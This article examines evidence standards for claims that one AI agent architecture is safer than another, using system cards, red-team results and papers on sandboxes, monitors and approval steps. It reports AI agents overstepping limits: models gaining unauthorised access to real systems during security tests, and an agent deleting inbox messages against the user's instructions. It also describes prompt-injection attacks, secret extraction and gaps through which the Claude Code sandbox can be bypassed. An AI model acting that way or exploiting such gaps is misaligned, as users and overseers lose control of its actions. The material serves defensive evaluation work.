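# Evidence standards for comparative safety claims about AI agent architectures

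## What is being compared when one AI agent is called safer than another?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program trained to produce text, carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It might search a mailbox, browse websites, write and run code, or send messages on someone's behalf. Because agents act, their errors and weaknesses to attack have effects outside the conversation, and people who build or buy agents want to know which are safer. Developers, researchers and vendors often make comparative safety claims, stating that one agent is safer than another or that a certain design is the safest available.

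To check a claim that one AI agent is safer than another, we first need to know what is being compared. The comparison should be between agent architectures, each made up of a model and its scaffold, tools, permissions, memory and monitors. People usually name a model, but the same model can be part of a cautious system or a reckless one.

### One agent and one email

Suppose an office manager types a request: find the supplier's email about Thursday's delivery and reply with a time when I'm free.

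The model only takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program around it, the scaffold, handles everything else, including opening the mailbox. The scaffold builds a prompt from the manager's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and feeds it to the model. The model outputs a line in an agreed format specifying a mailbox search. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the supplier's message into the next prompt. It adds the calendar in the same way. After another round or two, the model produces a draft reply and a request to send it.

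The mailbox search, the calendar lookup and the send function are the agent's tools. Permissions determine what each tool can do. The search might cover one folder or the whole company's mail, and the send function might accept any address or only those the manager has written to before. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the scaffold puts into later prompts (for example, that a supplier only delivers before noon). On its product page *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic promotes the model as one that "uses memory to learn across sessions". Memory is convenient, but it also means that a bad note from today can influence a task next week.

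The reply may first have to pass a runtime monitor, a component outside the model that allows or denies each action before it takes effect. The monitor can be a simple rule, such as no attachments to outside addresses, or a second model trained to spot dangerous actions. The scaffold may also show the manager the draft and wait for approval. In an article on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat advised security teams to limit what an agent can reach and to require human approval for high-risk operations, both of which concern parts of the system other than the model.

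Two firms could run this email agent on the same model and truthfully name that model in their brochures, even if one limits the send function to known addresses and requires a click before every message, and the other does neither.

### The main designs

The email agent is a single agent in a loop. The model reasons about what to do, requests a tool call, receives the result and reasons again until the task is done.

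In an orchestrator-with-specialists architecture, one model breaks the task into pieces, hands them to other agents that each have their own instructions and tools, and assembles the results. This adds a place where errors can enter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model, mentions preliminary internal measurements suggesting that the model, as orchestrator, can pass on its subagents' claims to the user without verifying them.

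In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes out the steps before the agent reads any outside content, and the scaffold then carries them out. In strict versions, outside content read during execution can fill in details of a step, such as a date from a supplier's email, but cannot add a new step.

When a model runs behind a monitor, an external system screens its actions and sometimes its inputs. Anthropic sells a version of this called auto mode. Detectors called probes inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier, which is a runtime monitor in the sense used here, blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attack therefore has to get past both.

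Real products mix these designs. Each specialist under an orchestrator is usually its own loop, and any of the designs can have a monitor in front of it. Finding out which design fails less often requires experiments, because it can't be inferred from the names alone.

### Where the harm comes from

Current testing focuses mostly on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example close to the office manager's case. An email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is, since the same email can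 go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to this attack.

In other cases the user means harm, and the safety question is whether the agent should have refused to do what the user asked. Testers measure this differently, by giving the agent requests it should refuse and counting how often it does.

Sometimes there is no attacker. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes asking an agent running Claude Fable 5 to look into a stray scrollbar in some software. When Willison returned, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari, though nobody had told it to use a browser. That incident was minor, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems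 of three organisations during security tests.

A comparative safety claim often covers only one of these sources of harm, and the ranking can change with the source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, allows a comparison with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.7:

- **Misuse, coding.** As a coding agent, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of runs on 61 forbidden requests, against 91.15% for Opus 4.7.
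- **Misuse, computer use.** When the agent operated a computer in a sandbox, the order flipped: Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% of harmful tasks and Opus 4.7 refused 89.29%.
- **Prompt injection, coding.** Without added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7.
- **Prompt injection, browser.** Here Opus 4.8 did better, at 31.5% of attempts against 40.0%.
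- **No attacker.** Anthropic reported far fewer reckless and destructive actions than with the two previous Opus models, although pilot users still complained of deleted files where the task only debatably required it.

So is Opus 4.8 safer than Opus 4.7? On these numbers nobody can say without first choosing a harm and a setting. (The injection figures are for runs with "thinking" on, meaning that the model writes out reasoning before it acts.)

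### How testers count failures

The 61 forbidden coding requests are an example of a test suite, a set of scenarios that testers choose in advance and score by a fixed rule. Everyone who runs the suite uses the same scenarios, and the result is a number.

A red-team log records what people or programs tried in order to make a system fail, and what happened. For the Opus 4.8 release, Anthropic and the security-testing firm Gray Swan held a one-week contest with 12 scenarios. Experts competed for prizes by finding prompt injections that worked, without knowing which model they were attacking. A full record of the contest, including the failed attempts, would be a red-team log. Testers can turn such a log into a test suite by replaying the successful attacks against other systems.

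Both kinds of exercise can yield an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that a judge finds the attacker to have achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. A quoted rate is incomplete without the number of attempts allowed. In Anthropic's coding test, with Opus 4.8 thinking and no safeguards in place, an automated attacker succeeded on the 7.03% of single attempts given above, but when it had 200 attempts at each goal, it reached 57.5% of the goals at least once.

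### One model, with and without its safeguards

The browser test in the same system card shows most clearly why the unit of comparison matters. The model works as a browser agent, viewing web pages through screenshots or extracted text and acting on them. Professional red-teamers found attacks that worked in complex web environments, and Anthropic kept 129 of those environments out of the models' training. Each environment exposes the agent to planted instructions while it works. The testers made ten attempts per environment, and a program inside the environment checked whether each injection succeeded. Injections the model never viewed did not count.

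The company tested the models with and without product safeguards. In July it published a result for Opus 4.8 under auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. All figures below are for models with thinking on.

| System tested | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, safeguards of May 2026 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
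| Opus 4.8, auto mode (July 2026) | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Mythos Preview, safeguards of May 2026 | 2.4% | 6.2% |

The first three rows use the same model, yet the attack success rate in the second is about one sixtieth of the rate in the first. Anthropic switched the probes off in the first row to measure the raw model, so anyone who says "Opus 4.8 falls for 31.5% of browser attacks" is describing a system that customers of at least one product cannot get. Claude Cowork, one of the products the test was designed to represent, always runs with the probes on, as Anthropic notes in the July card. Developers can still use the figure to judge how well the model resists attacks by itself and how much protection the safeguards must add.

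In the same table, adding safeguards reverses the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not put on general sale. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview is much harder to hijack. With them, Opus 4.8 has the lower hijacking rate by both measures, though the margins are small and a handful of environments separates the two.

What "with safeguards" means also varies. The drop from 0.5% to 0.08% came from changing the safeguards while keeping the same model, though with at most 1,290 attempts, that is roughly a drop from six successes to one. Anthropic had reported a larger drop for the older Opus 4.5, using a different attacker, from 7.6% with the original safeguards to 1.4% with improved ones. The rate for the model alone was 8.0%, so a buyer who had heard only that the product "has safeguards" could have been getting almost no protection from them.

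According to the card, the browser figures come from attacks that red-teamers adapted to Opus 4.7 and testers then reused on the other models. VentureBeat, in an article comparing the disclosures of four AI developers, instead described the attacker as adapting in real time. Anthropic warns that the results may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. An attacker who worked directly against the protected Opus 4.8 system might well do better than 0.5%. Even so, the article is right to advise buyers to get the vendor's written confirmation of which published number applies to the system they will run.

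A safety result listed under one model's name can depend on another model's responses. Fable 5.1 ships with classifiers that detect dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests and can pass them to an older model to answer. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 against a new, stronger automated attacker in coding environments, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without the probes. All of those successes came through responses from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The published rate is therefore accurate for the system as a whole but misleading about Fable 5.1 itself.

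One model can also be released under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) states that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access. A claim that one is safer than the other would be about what surrounds the model, such as its safeguards and who is allowed to use it.

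### What people offer as evidence

People support comparative safety claims with four main kinds of evidence. A documented restriction is a written statement of what a system cannot or may not do, such as a manual's assurance that the email agent can send only to addresses in the manager's contacts. A formal specification states such a requirement mathematically, so that someone can try to prove that all or part of the system meets it. Test-suite results give the agent's failure rate on scenarios chosen beforehand, such as a hundred inboxes with instructions planted in some of the messages. Red-team logs show what happened when people or programs tried to make that particular agent fail, and how much effort they put in.

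## What would "safest" have to mean?

This evidence is of little use until the claim it supports has a definite meaning. "Safe", "safer", "as safe as" and "safest" express different claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

### Four different statements

A system is safe if its risk is below a stated limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from safety-critical engineering to assess AI agents, and cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For the office manager's email agent, a firm might set the limit at one leaked message per 100,000 tasks. Someone has to choose a limit before the claim that an agent is safe can be true or false.

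One system can be safer than another without being safe enough to use. For example, an agent that leaks mail in one task out of ten is safer than one that leaks it in one out of five, but both leak too often for anyone to install.

"As safe as" means that the difference between two systems lies within a stated margin. Two agents almost never have exactly equal failure rates, so without a margin the phrase would nearly always be false. A firm switching to a cheaper agent might accept one extra leak per 100,000 tasks, and it then has to show that the difference is smaller than that. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a test with a handful of runs will miss almost any difference.

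A system is the safest in a named set if it is at least as safe as every other member. Several members can tie for safest, and the safest member may still be unsafe. A buyer can establish that an agent is "the safest of the four agents we tried". "The safest available" is much harder to establish, because someone first has to list what is available, and the claim can become false when a competitor ships an update.

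Safety also differs from security, robustness, reliability and alignment. A system is secure if it withstands deliberate attacks, robust if it keeps working when conditions change, reliable if it performs consistently and fails predictably, and aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Safety concerns harm, whatever the cause. An email agent that no attacker can hijack may still send the salary list to a customer by mistake. An agent that sends out the salary list every Friday is reliable but still harmful. A well-aligned agent can also cause harm if a forged message deceives it.

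Rabanser and colleagues separate these. They measured behaviour under ordinary variation and faults, but not under attack, and used "safety" narrowly to mean how bad the consequences are when something goes wrong. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Their "robust" covers things like tool timeouts, renamed data fields and rephrased instructions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, Anthropic calls that model its "most robust" to date against prompt injection, which most people would call security. A buyer who compared the two "robustness" results would be comparing resistance to ordinary variation and faults with resistance to deliberate attacks.

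### Why there may be no safest system

Failure rates rank all systems from best to worst when there is only one harm, but usually not when there are several. One system dominates another if it is no worse on every harm and better on at least one. If each system is better on some harm, neither dominates, and the failure rates alone don't rank them. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order.

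By this definition, neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 4.7 dominates the other. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also had mixed results. Anthropic reports that it did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in its system card. Without production safeguards, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result up to then on an outside prompt injection benchmark but scored between two older models on coding and computer-use safety.

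Dominance becomes rarer as the list of harms grows. If a coin toss decided which of two systems was better on each harm, one would dominate the other half the time with two harms, but only one time in sixteen with five. Real failure rates tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more likely than that in practice. Still, a set of systems can easily have no safest member. It will have at least one system that no other dominates, but that is a weaker distinction, which several systems can share.

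To get a full ranking anyway, someone has to decide how much each harm counts. Rabanser and colleagues do this openly. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% of tasks. Is that right? If the low-severity violation is a small overcharge and the high-severity one exposes every customer's records, a ratio of four to one looks far too small. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic, and fixed weights that span only a factor of four can't represent that.

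The Princeton team left safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still score well. They treat any worsening in safety as a separate hard constraint. But the safety score is itself an average over tasks, so it can also hide rare catastrophic harm. The weights are a reasonable default for research, but a buyer who relies on the resulting ranking adopts them and should be able to justify them for the intended use.

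### A system that does nothing

If safety means only the absence of harm, no agent could be safer than an email agent that refuses every request or one whose runtime monitor denies every call, because neither ever leaks a message.

An agent can get a perfect safety score while failing most of its tasks, because failing to answer a research question usually harms nobody. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) includes a reliability table for GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the March 2026 version of Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, the top three agents all have a safety score of 1.00, and they solved 28.1%, 71.5% and 74.7% of the tasks. Six of the other nine agents also have a score of 1.00 after rounding, including one that solved only 20.0%.

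Rounding also hides violations by one of those agents that scored 1.00. Its harm score is 0.33, which means that its violations averaged 0.67 in severity, between medium and high, but they were rare enough that the total still rounded to 1.00. A language model judged the results, so its mistakes also affect the scores.

The table reports accuracy next to safety, so a reader who uses both columns won't be misled. But quoting the safety column alone would be a mistake, especially for a benchmark that gives agents few chances to do damage. Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents on simulated customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. In that test, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

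A safety comparison should also report benign task success, the share of harmless tasks that a system completes. The Opus 4.5 system card includes such a test. Anthropic ran four models in Claude Code, its coding tool, on 49 malicious prompts and 61 prompts that were harmless or "dual-use" (legitimate security work that could also help an attacker), with ten runs per prompt. It then repeated the test with extra safety instructions and a reminder to check whether each file the model reads is malicious.

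| Model | Malicious requests refused | Other requests completed | Refused, with extra instructions | Completed, with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 93.07% | 97.35% | 96.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 84.92% | 96.73% | 86.07% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 96.56% | 95.10% | 98.20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 94.43% | 84.29% | 98.52% |

Opus 4.5 dominates Haiku 4.5, since it refuses more of the malicious requests and completes more of the others, with or without the instructions. It does not dominate Sonnet 4.5, which completes more legitimate work. The clearest result in the table is that adding the instructions improved both columns for all four models. The version with instructions therefore dominates the version without, and preferring it doesn't require deciding how to weight the two columns.

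Choosing between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 does take weights, and the weights depend on who sends the requests. Suppose that one in every hundred sensitive requests is malicious. At the rates with extra instructions, Opus 4.5 would stop about two more malicious requests in every 10,000 than Sonnet 4.5 would, and would leave about 166 more legitimate ones undone. Preferring it on these figures means valuing one stopped attack above roughly 74 completed jobs. For malware that may be an easy choice; for a slightly shady web scraper it may not. (The gaps amount to about eleven runs out of 490 and ten out of 610, so chance could account for much of both.)

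In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the model's system card, thezvi noted that the model refused 0.23% of benign requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and wrote that "One person's safety improvements are often another man's needless refusals". Both rates are small, but the remark applies to any system card that counts refusals of only harmful or only benign requests.

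For some harms, however, the useless system is the right comparison. A buyer can always choose not to install an agent, and an agent that isn't installed will never help anyone build a biological weapon or wipe a production database. If a harm is severe and irreversible enough, no amount of usefulness makes up for it. Developers sometimes act on this view. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

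The reply is right about catastrophic harms but not about ordinary ones. If the office manager has no agent, a person answers the supplier, and people also send emails to the wrong address. A sensible comparison therefore has two steps. The buyer first rules out any system whose risk of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, however useful it is, and then compares the remaining systems on lesser harms and benign task success together. A system that refuses everything will pass the first step but do badly in the second because it completes no tasks.

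### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

Even when two systems are equally useful and only one harm is considered, which system is safer can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In an invented example, system A fails on 1% of attempts in every scenario, while system B fails on half of attempts in 5% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes k attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^k against A and 0.05 × (1 − 0.5^k) against B.

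| Attempts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 4.84% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |

When an attacker gets one attempt, A looks two and a half times safer than B. At five attempts the two are nearly level, and at 100 the attacker beats A in most scenarios while B still holds in 95% of them. The ranking reverses because A has a slight weakness in every scenario, which a persistent attacker will find, whereas B has serious weaknesses in a few scenarios and is sound in the rest.

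Which row matters depends on the threat model. The bottom row matters if attackers can retry freely, as they can when sending poisoned emails. The top row matters if a failed attempt raises an alarm and locks the attacker out. The tasks matter too, because a firm whose work falls within B's bad 5% will see B fail half the time, whatever its average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* makes the general point that agent rankings shift with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulties, and recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents comes from particular pairings of agent and task.

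Published results contain reversals of this kind, though the ones in the Opus 4.5 card are slight. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 as a computer-use agent with thinking on, adding safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with safeguards and 85.7% without them. Those percentages match 13 and 12 successes out of 14, so the reversal may rest on a single attack goal and is weak evidence that the safeguards did harm. A fair reading is that the safeguards slowed the attacker down, but 200 attempts were enough to overcome that effect.

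### Taking one claim apart

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described the model as "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". The evidence was a chart of attack success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote out the figures, all for models with thinking on:

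| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column, so it would win at any of these three numbers of attempts. (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places after the first column, but the 0.1-point gap between them there is too small to matter.) The claim is well supported for a superlative, but it is incomplete, because a comparative safety claim has to name eight things and the announcement supplies only some of them.

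| What the claim has to name | What Anthropic's sentence and chart supply |
|---|---|
| Systems and versions | Five named models on the chart, "any other frontier model" in the sentence |
| Configuration | Thinking on; nothing about product safeguards |
| Harms | Being tricked by "prompt-injection style attacks" |
| Threat model | Nothing about the attackers or what they knew |
| Number of attempts | 1, 10 and 100 |
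| Tasks | Not described |
| Benign task success | Not given |
| Date | November 2025 |

The system card fills several of these gaps. In it, Anthropic says that the attacks came from a public arena where thousands of red-teamers attacked frontier models, and that Gray Swan picked attacks that had succeeded against several models. The harms were breaches of confidentiality, the pursuit of conflicting objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions. The announcement has a single chart, while the card has two. One covers only indirect prompt injection, as in the poisoned-email case, and the other adds direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Success rates were higher for every model when direct attacks were included. The title of the announcement's chart doesn't make clear which kind it covers, which matters to a firm that trusts its users.

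The three figures also imply that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of failure at each independent attempt, about 38% would have failed by the tenth attempt and 99% by the hundredth. The observed rates are 33.6% and 63.0%. Opus 4.5 therefore falls somewhere between the invented systems A and B.

Attack success rates for the same model vary widely with the tasks and the attacker. In the card's coding test, where an automated attacker adapted to the model, attacks on Opus 4.5 with thinking on succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and for 10.0% of goals within 200 attempts. When the model was tested as a computer-use agent, no attacks succeeded with thinking on, but with thinking off and no safeguards, they succeeded for 28.6% of goals within 200 attempts. Results for its successor, Opus 4.6, also varied widely. VentureBeat reported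 no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface.

A claim can easily lose its conditions when people repeat it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* printed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as results of adaptive attacks in coding environments, but they came from a different test. Its claim of a "roughly 7x improvement" in coding for Opus 4.5 matches the card's coding figures (10.0%, against 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5), not the ones it printed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* was more careful to distinguish "safer" from "safe", adding in its headline that the model still falls to strong attacks "alarmingly often". Willison concluded that developers should keep designing applications on the assumption that a motivated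 attacker will get through.

Newer results depend on configuration too. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Opus 5's rate of zero in Anthropic's browser test holds only with auto mode switched on. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful user requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the bare API that developers use.

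The date matters because the set of rivals keeps changing. Opus 4.5 held its title against the models of late 2025, and later models have replaced it. By July 2026 Gray Swan had a newer benchmark for indirect injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relayed its finding that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. With a single attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, but comparing this with the 4.7% of 2025 doesn't show a twentyfold improvement, because the two figures come from different sets of attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

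## What can documented restrictions establish?

Attack success rates depend on who attacked, how often and when. Buyers who want steadier evidence can look at the documented restrictions on what an agent is able to do. A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and programs the agent's commands can reach, and a network limit restricts which outside servers they can reach. Read-only access lets the agent view data but not change it. A spending cap limits how much the agent can spend, and an approval step makes it wait for a person's consent.

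If the office manager's email agent has no means of sending mail, no hidden instruction can make it forward last month's messages, however skilled the attacker. But a statement such as "the agent cannot write to strangers" can describe several different situations.

### Four states of a restriction

Suppose the rule is that the agent may write only to people in the manager's contacts.

| State | The email agent | What it tells a buyer |
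|---|---|---|
| Stated | The rule appears in the manual | What the vendor promises |
| Instructed | The rule appears in the model's standing instructions | What the developer asked the model to do |
| Enforced | The send function checks every address and rejects strangers | What the agent cannot do through that function |
| Tested | Someone tried to make the installed agent write to strangers and checked whether any message left | How the rule held on this installation |

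Only enforcement and testing are evidence about behaviour. An instruction can affect behaviour, but its presence doesn't show how well it works. The extra safety instructions in Anthropic's Claude Code test made a difference, which we know only because Anthropic measured their effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

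Documentation also changes, and it sometimes overstates the protection a restriction provides. Anthropic's earlier documentation for the Claude Code sandbox said that even after a successful prompt injection "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", then listed several ways in which it might not. The newer version says that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". A comparison based on the older sentence would have treated Anthropic's assurance as evidence of security.

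### The subset argument

Restrictions can show that one system is at least as safe as another for a particular harm, without an estimate of failure rates. Suppose system A can take some of system B's actions and no others. If a harm requires an action that A lacks, A cannot cause it, so A does no more of that harm than B. This holds for any number of attempts and any attacker who can't give A new actions, even if the model changes. For example, an email agent that can only write drafts is at least as safe as one that can send mail, with respect to misdirected mail.

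The argument does not cover harms that both systems can still cause. The draft-only agent might delete messages, and it might do so more often than the other agent if it runs on a worse model. Even for the harms it does cover, the argument can fail in four ways.

One limitation is that vendors list the tools an agent can use, while the safety argument is about the effects it can have. A cap of $50 per payment doesn't prevent twenty payments of $50. Taking away an agent's file-editing tool achieves little if the agent can still edit files with shell commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Misled by a planted note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all permitted, but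 sending the report would disclose the invoice data the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to catch such cases by tracking what each file came from. They tested it on two small open models, with 120 malicious runs each. The number of runs with forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that were visible only across several steps, but it caught only 16 without its record of earlier steps. A rule applied to one call at a time will therefore miss most harms of this kind.

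Defaults can also differ from what a buyer infers from the document. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both coding agents with a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on a user's machine inside its sandbox by default, with network access off. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If it then can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Both products can accurately be described as having a sandbox, but only Codex uses it by default. Users can change the defaults of either product, and OpenAI documents a setting that gives Codex network access.

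Approval steps fail when people say yes too easily. Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or announcing a trip in public. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Those who wrote standing rules in advance blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the requests. These figures shouldn't be read as rates of harm, because no real money or data was at stake and some of the seven actions were arguably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

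The approval study by Hossain and colleagues had clearer violations. Its 80 volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action, the original restriction and a full log. Half of the requests were malicious. People may well pay less attention in an office, where almost every request is harmless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Clicking "always allow" also changes the restriction itself. It spares the user further prompts but silently widens what the system trusts, a tradeoff that *Reframing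 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Code can make an agent wait for approval, but what the approval step prevents depends on the person, so comparisons have to treat that person as part of the system.

Finally, a restriction may remove an action that could prevent harm. If someone shares a folder with the wrong client, an agent that can change sharing settings could revoke access within seconds, while a read-only agent could at most alert someone. The subset argument covers only harms that an agent causes by acting, so the more restricted system can still be worse at preventing other harms.

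### A checklist for enforcement

Computer security has had a standard for enforced restrictions since the 1970s. A reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy, must meet three requirements. It must always be invoked, so that no access bypasses it. It must be tamperproof, so that the program it controls can't alter the monitor or its rules. And it must be small enough to verify, either by examining all of it or by proving it correct. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes these requirements as a checklist for agent defences. Anthropic documents the Claude Code sandbox in enough detail to try applying the checklist to it.

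Claude Code's sandbox is not always invoked, because it is off by default and covers only shell commands when on. The agent's own file and web tools run outside it, as do the user's automatic scripts and local MCP servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other services. A rule that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may submit a request to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person, a classifier or nobody reviews that request. Administrators can require the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and forbid the retry. To cover the file tools as well, they have to put the whole Claude Code process inside a container or something similar.

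Claude Code's sandbox is largely tamperproof with the right settings. It blocks writes to Claude Code's configuration files, even if the user has allowed writes to the surrounding directory. But turning off file isolation and keeping only the network limit removes that protection, so a command could then rewrite the settings to widen its own access. A code repository can also contain settings that loosen the sandbox unless an administrator has locked them, which matters when a stranger wrote the repository.

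The requirement that the sandbox be small enough to verify is the hardest to accept as met. Outsiders can inspect its core, an open-source package built on operating-system features. But what a command may do depends on several settings files, which Claude Code merges under rules that change between versions. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled them. In auto mode, a classifier, which nobody can verify by reading it, also rules on some requests to leave the sandbox.

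With its default settings, Claude Code's sandbox falls short as a reference monitor, but a locked-down installation inside a container comes much closer. Anthropic also lists commands that users can have the agent run to confirm that the sandbox works, which is a small test of the deployed configuration. The gaps are visible because Anthropic described them, so they don't show that Claude Code is less safe than a competitor that publishes little about its security.

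A monitor that passes all three checks can still enforce a poor policy. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which compares each tool call against fixed rules, on a small open model. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence was no more successful, at 2.6%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls the rules allowed.

### Nine defences and three secrets

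*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) directly compares instructed and enforced restrictions. In its experiment, one model had three secrets in its standing instructions, and a second model tried to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round and adapted to the responses for up to 500 rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, including one with no defence. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

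Four defences relied on the model to protect itself, through security rules, markers around user input, a ranking of instructions, or rules repeated at both ends of the prompt. In the longer runs, all four gave way between rounds 49 and 277. A fifth defence screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a classifier, and it fell first, at round 39. The output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing pieces of the standing instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for the filter alone and the filter combined with everything else, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, or 15,000 for each.)

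For this task, the output filter worked better than instructions to the model because a program could recognise the harm exactly. As Deep and colleagues explain, the output filter only had to match a short list of known strings, whereas an input filter has to catch endless phrasings of an attack. Running outside the model does not by itself explain the advantage, since the input screen also ran outside the model and did worst.

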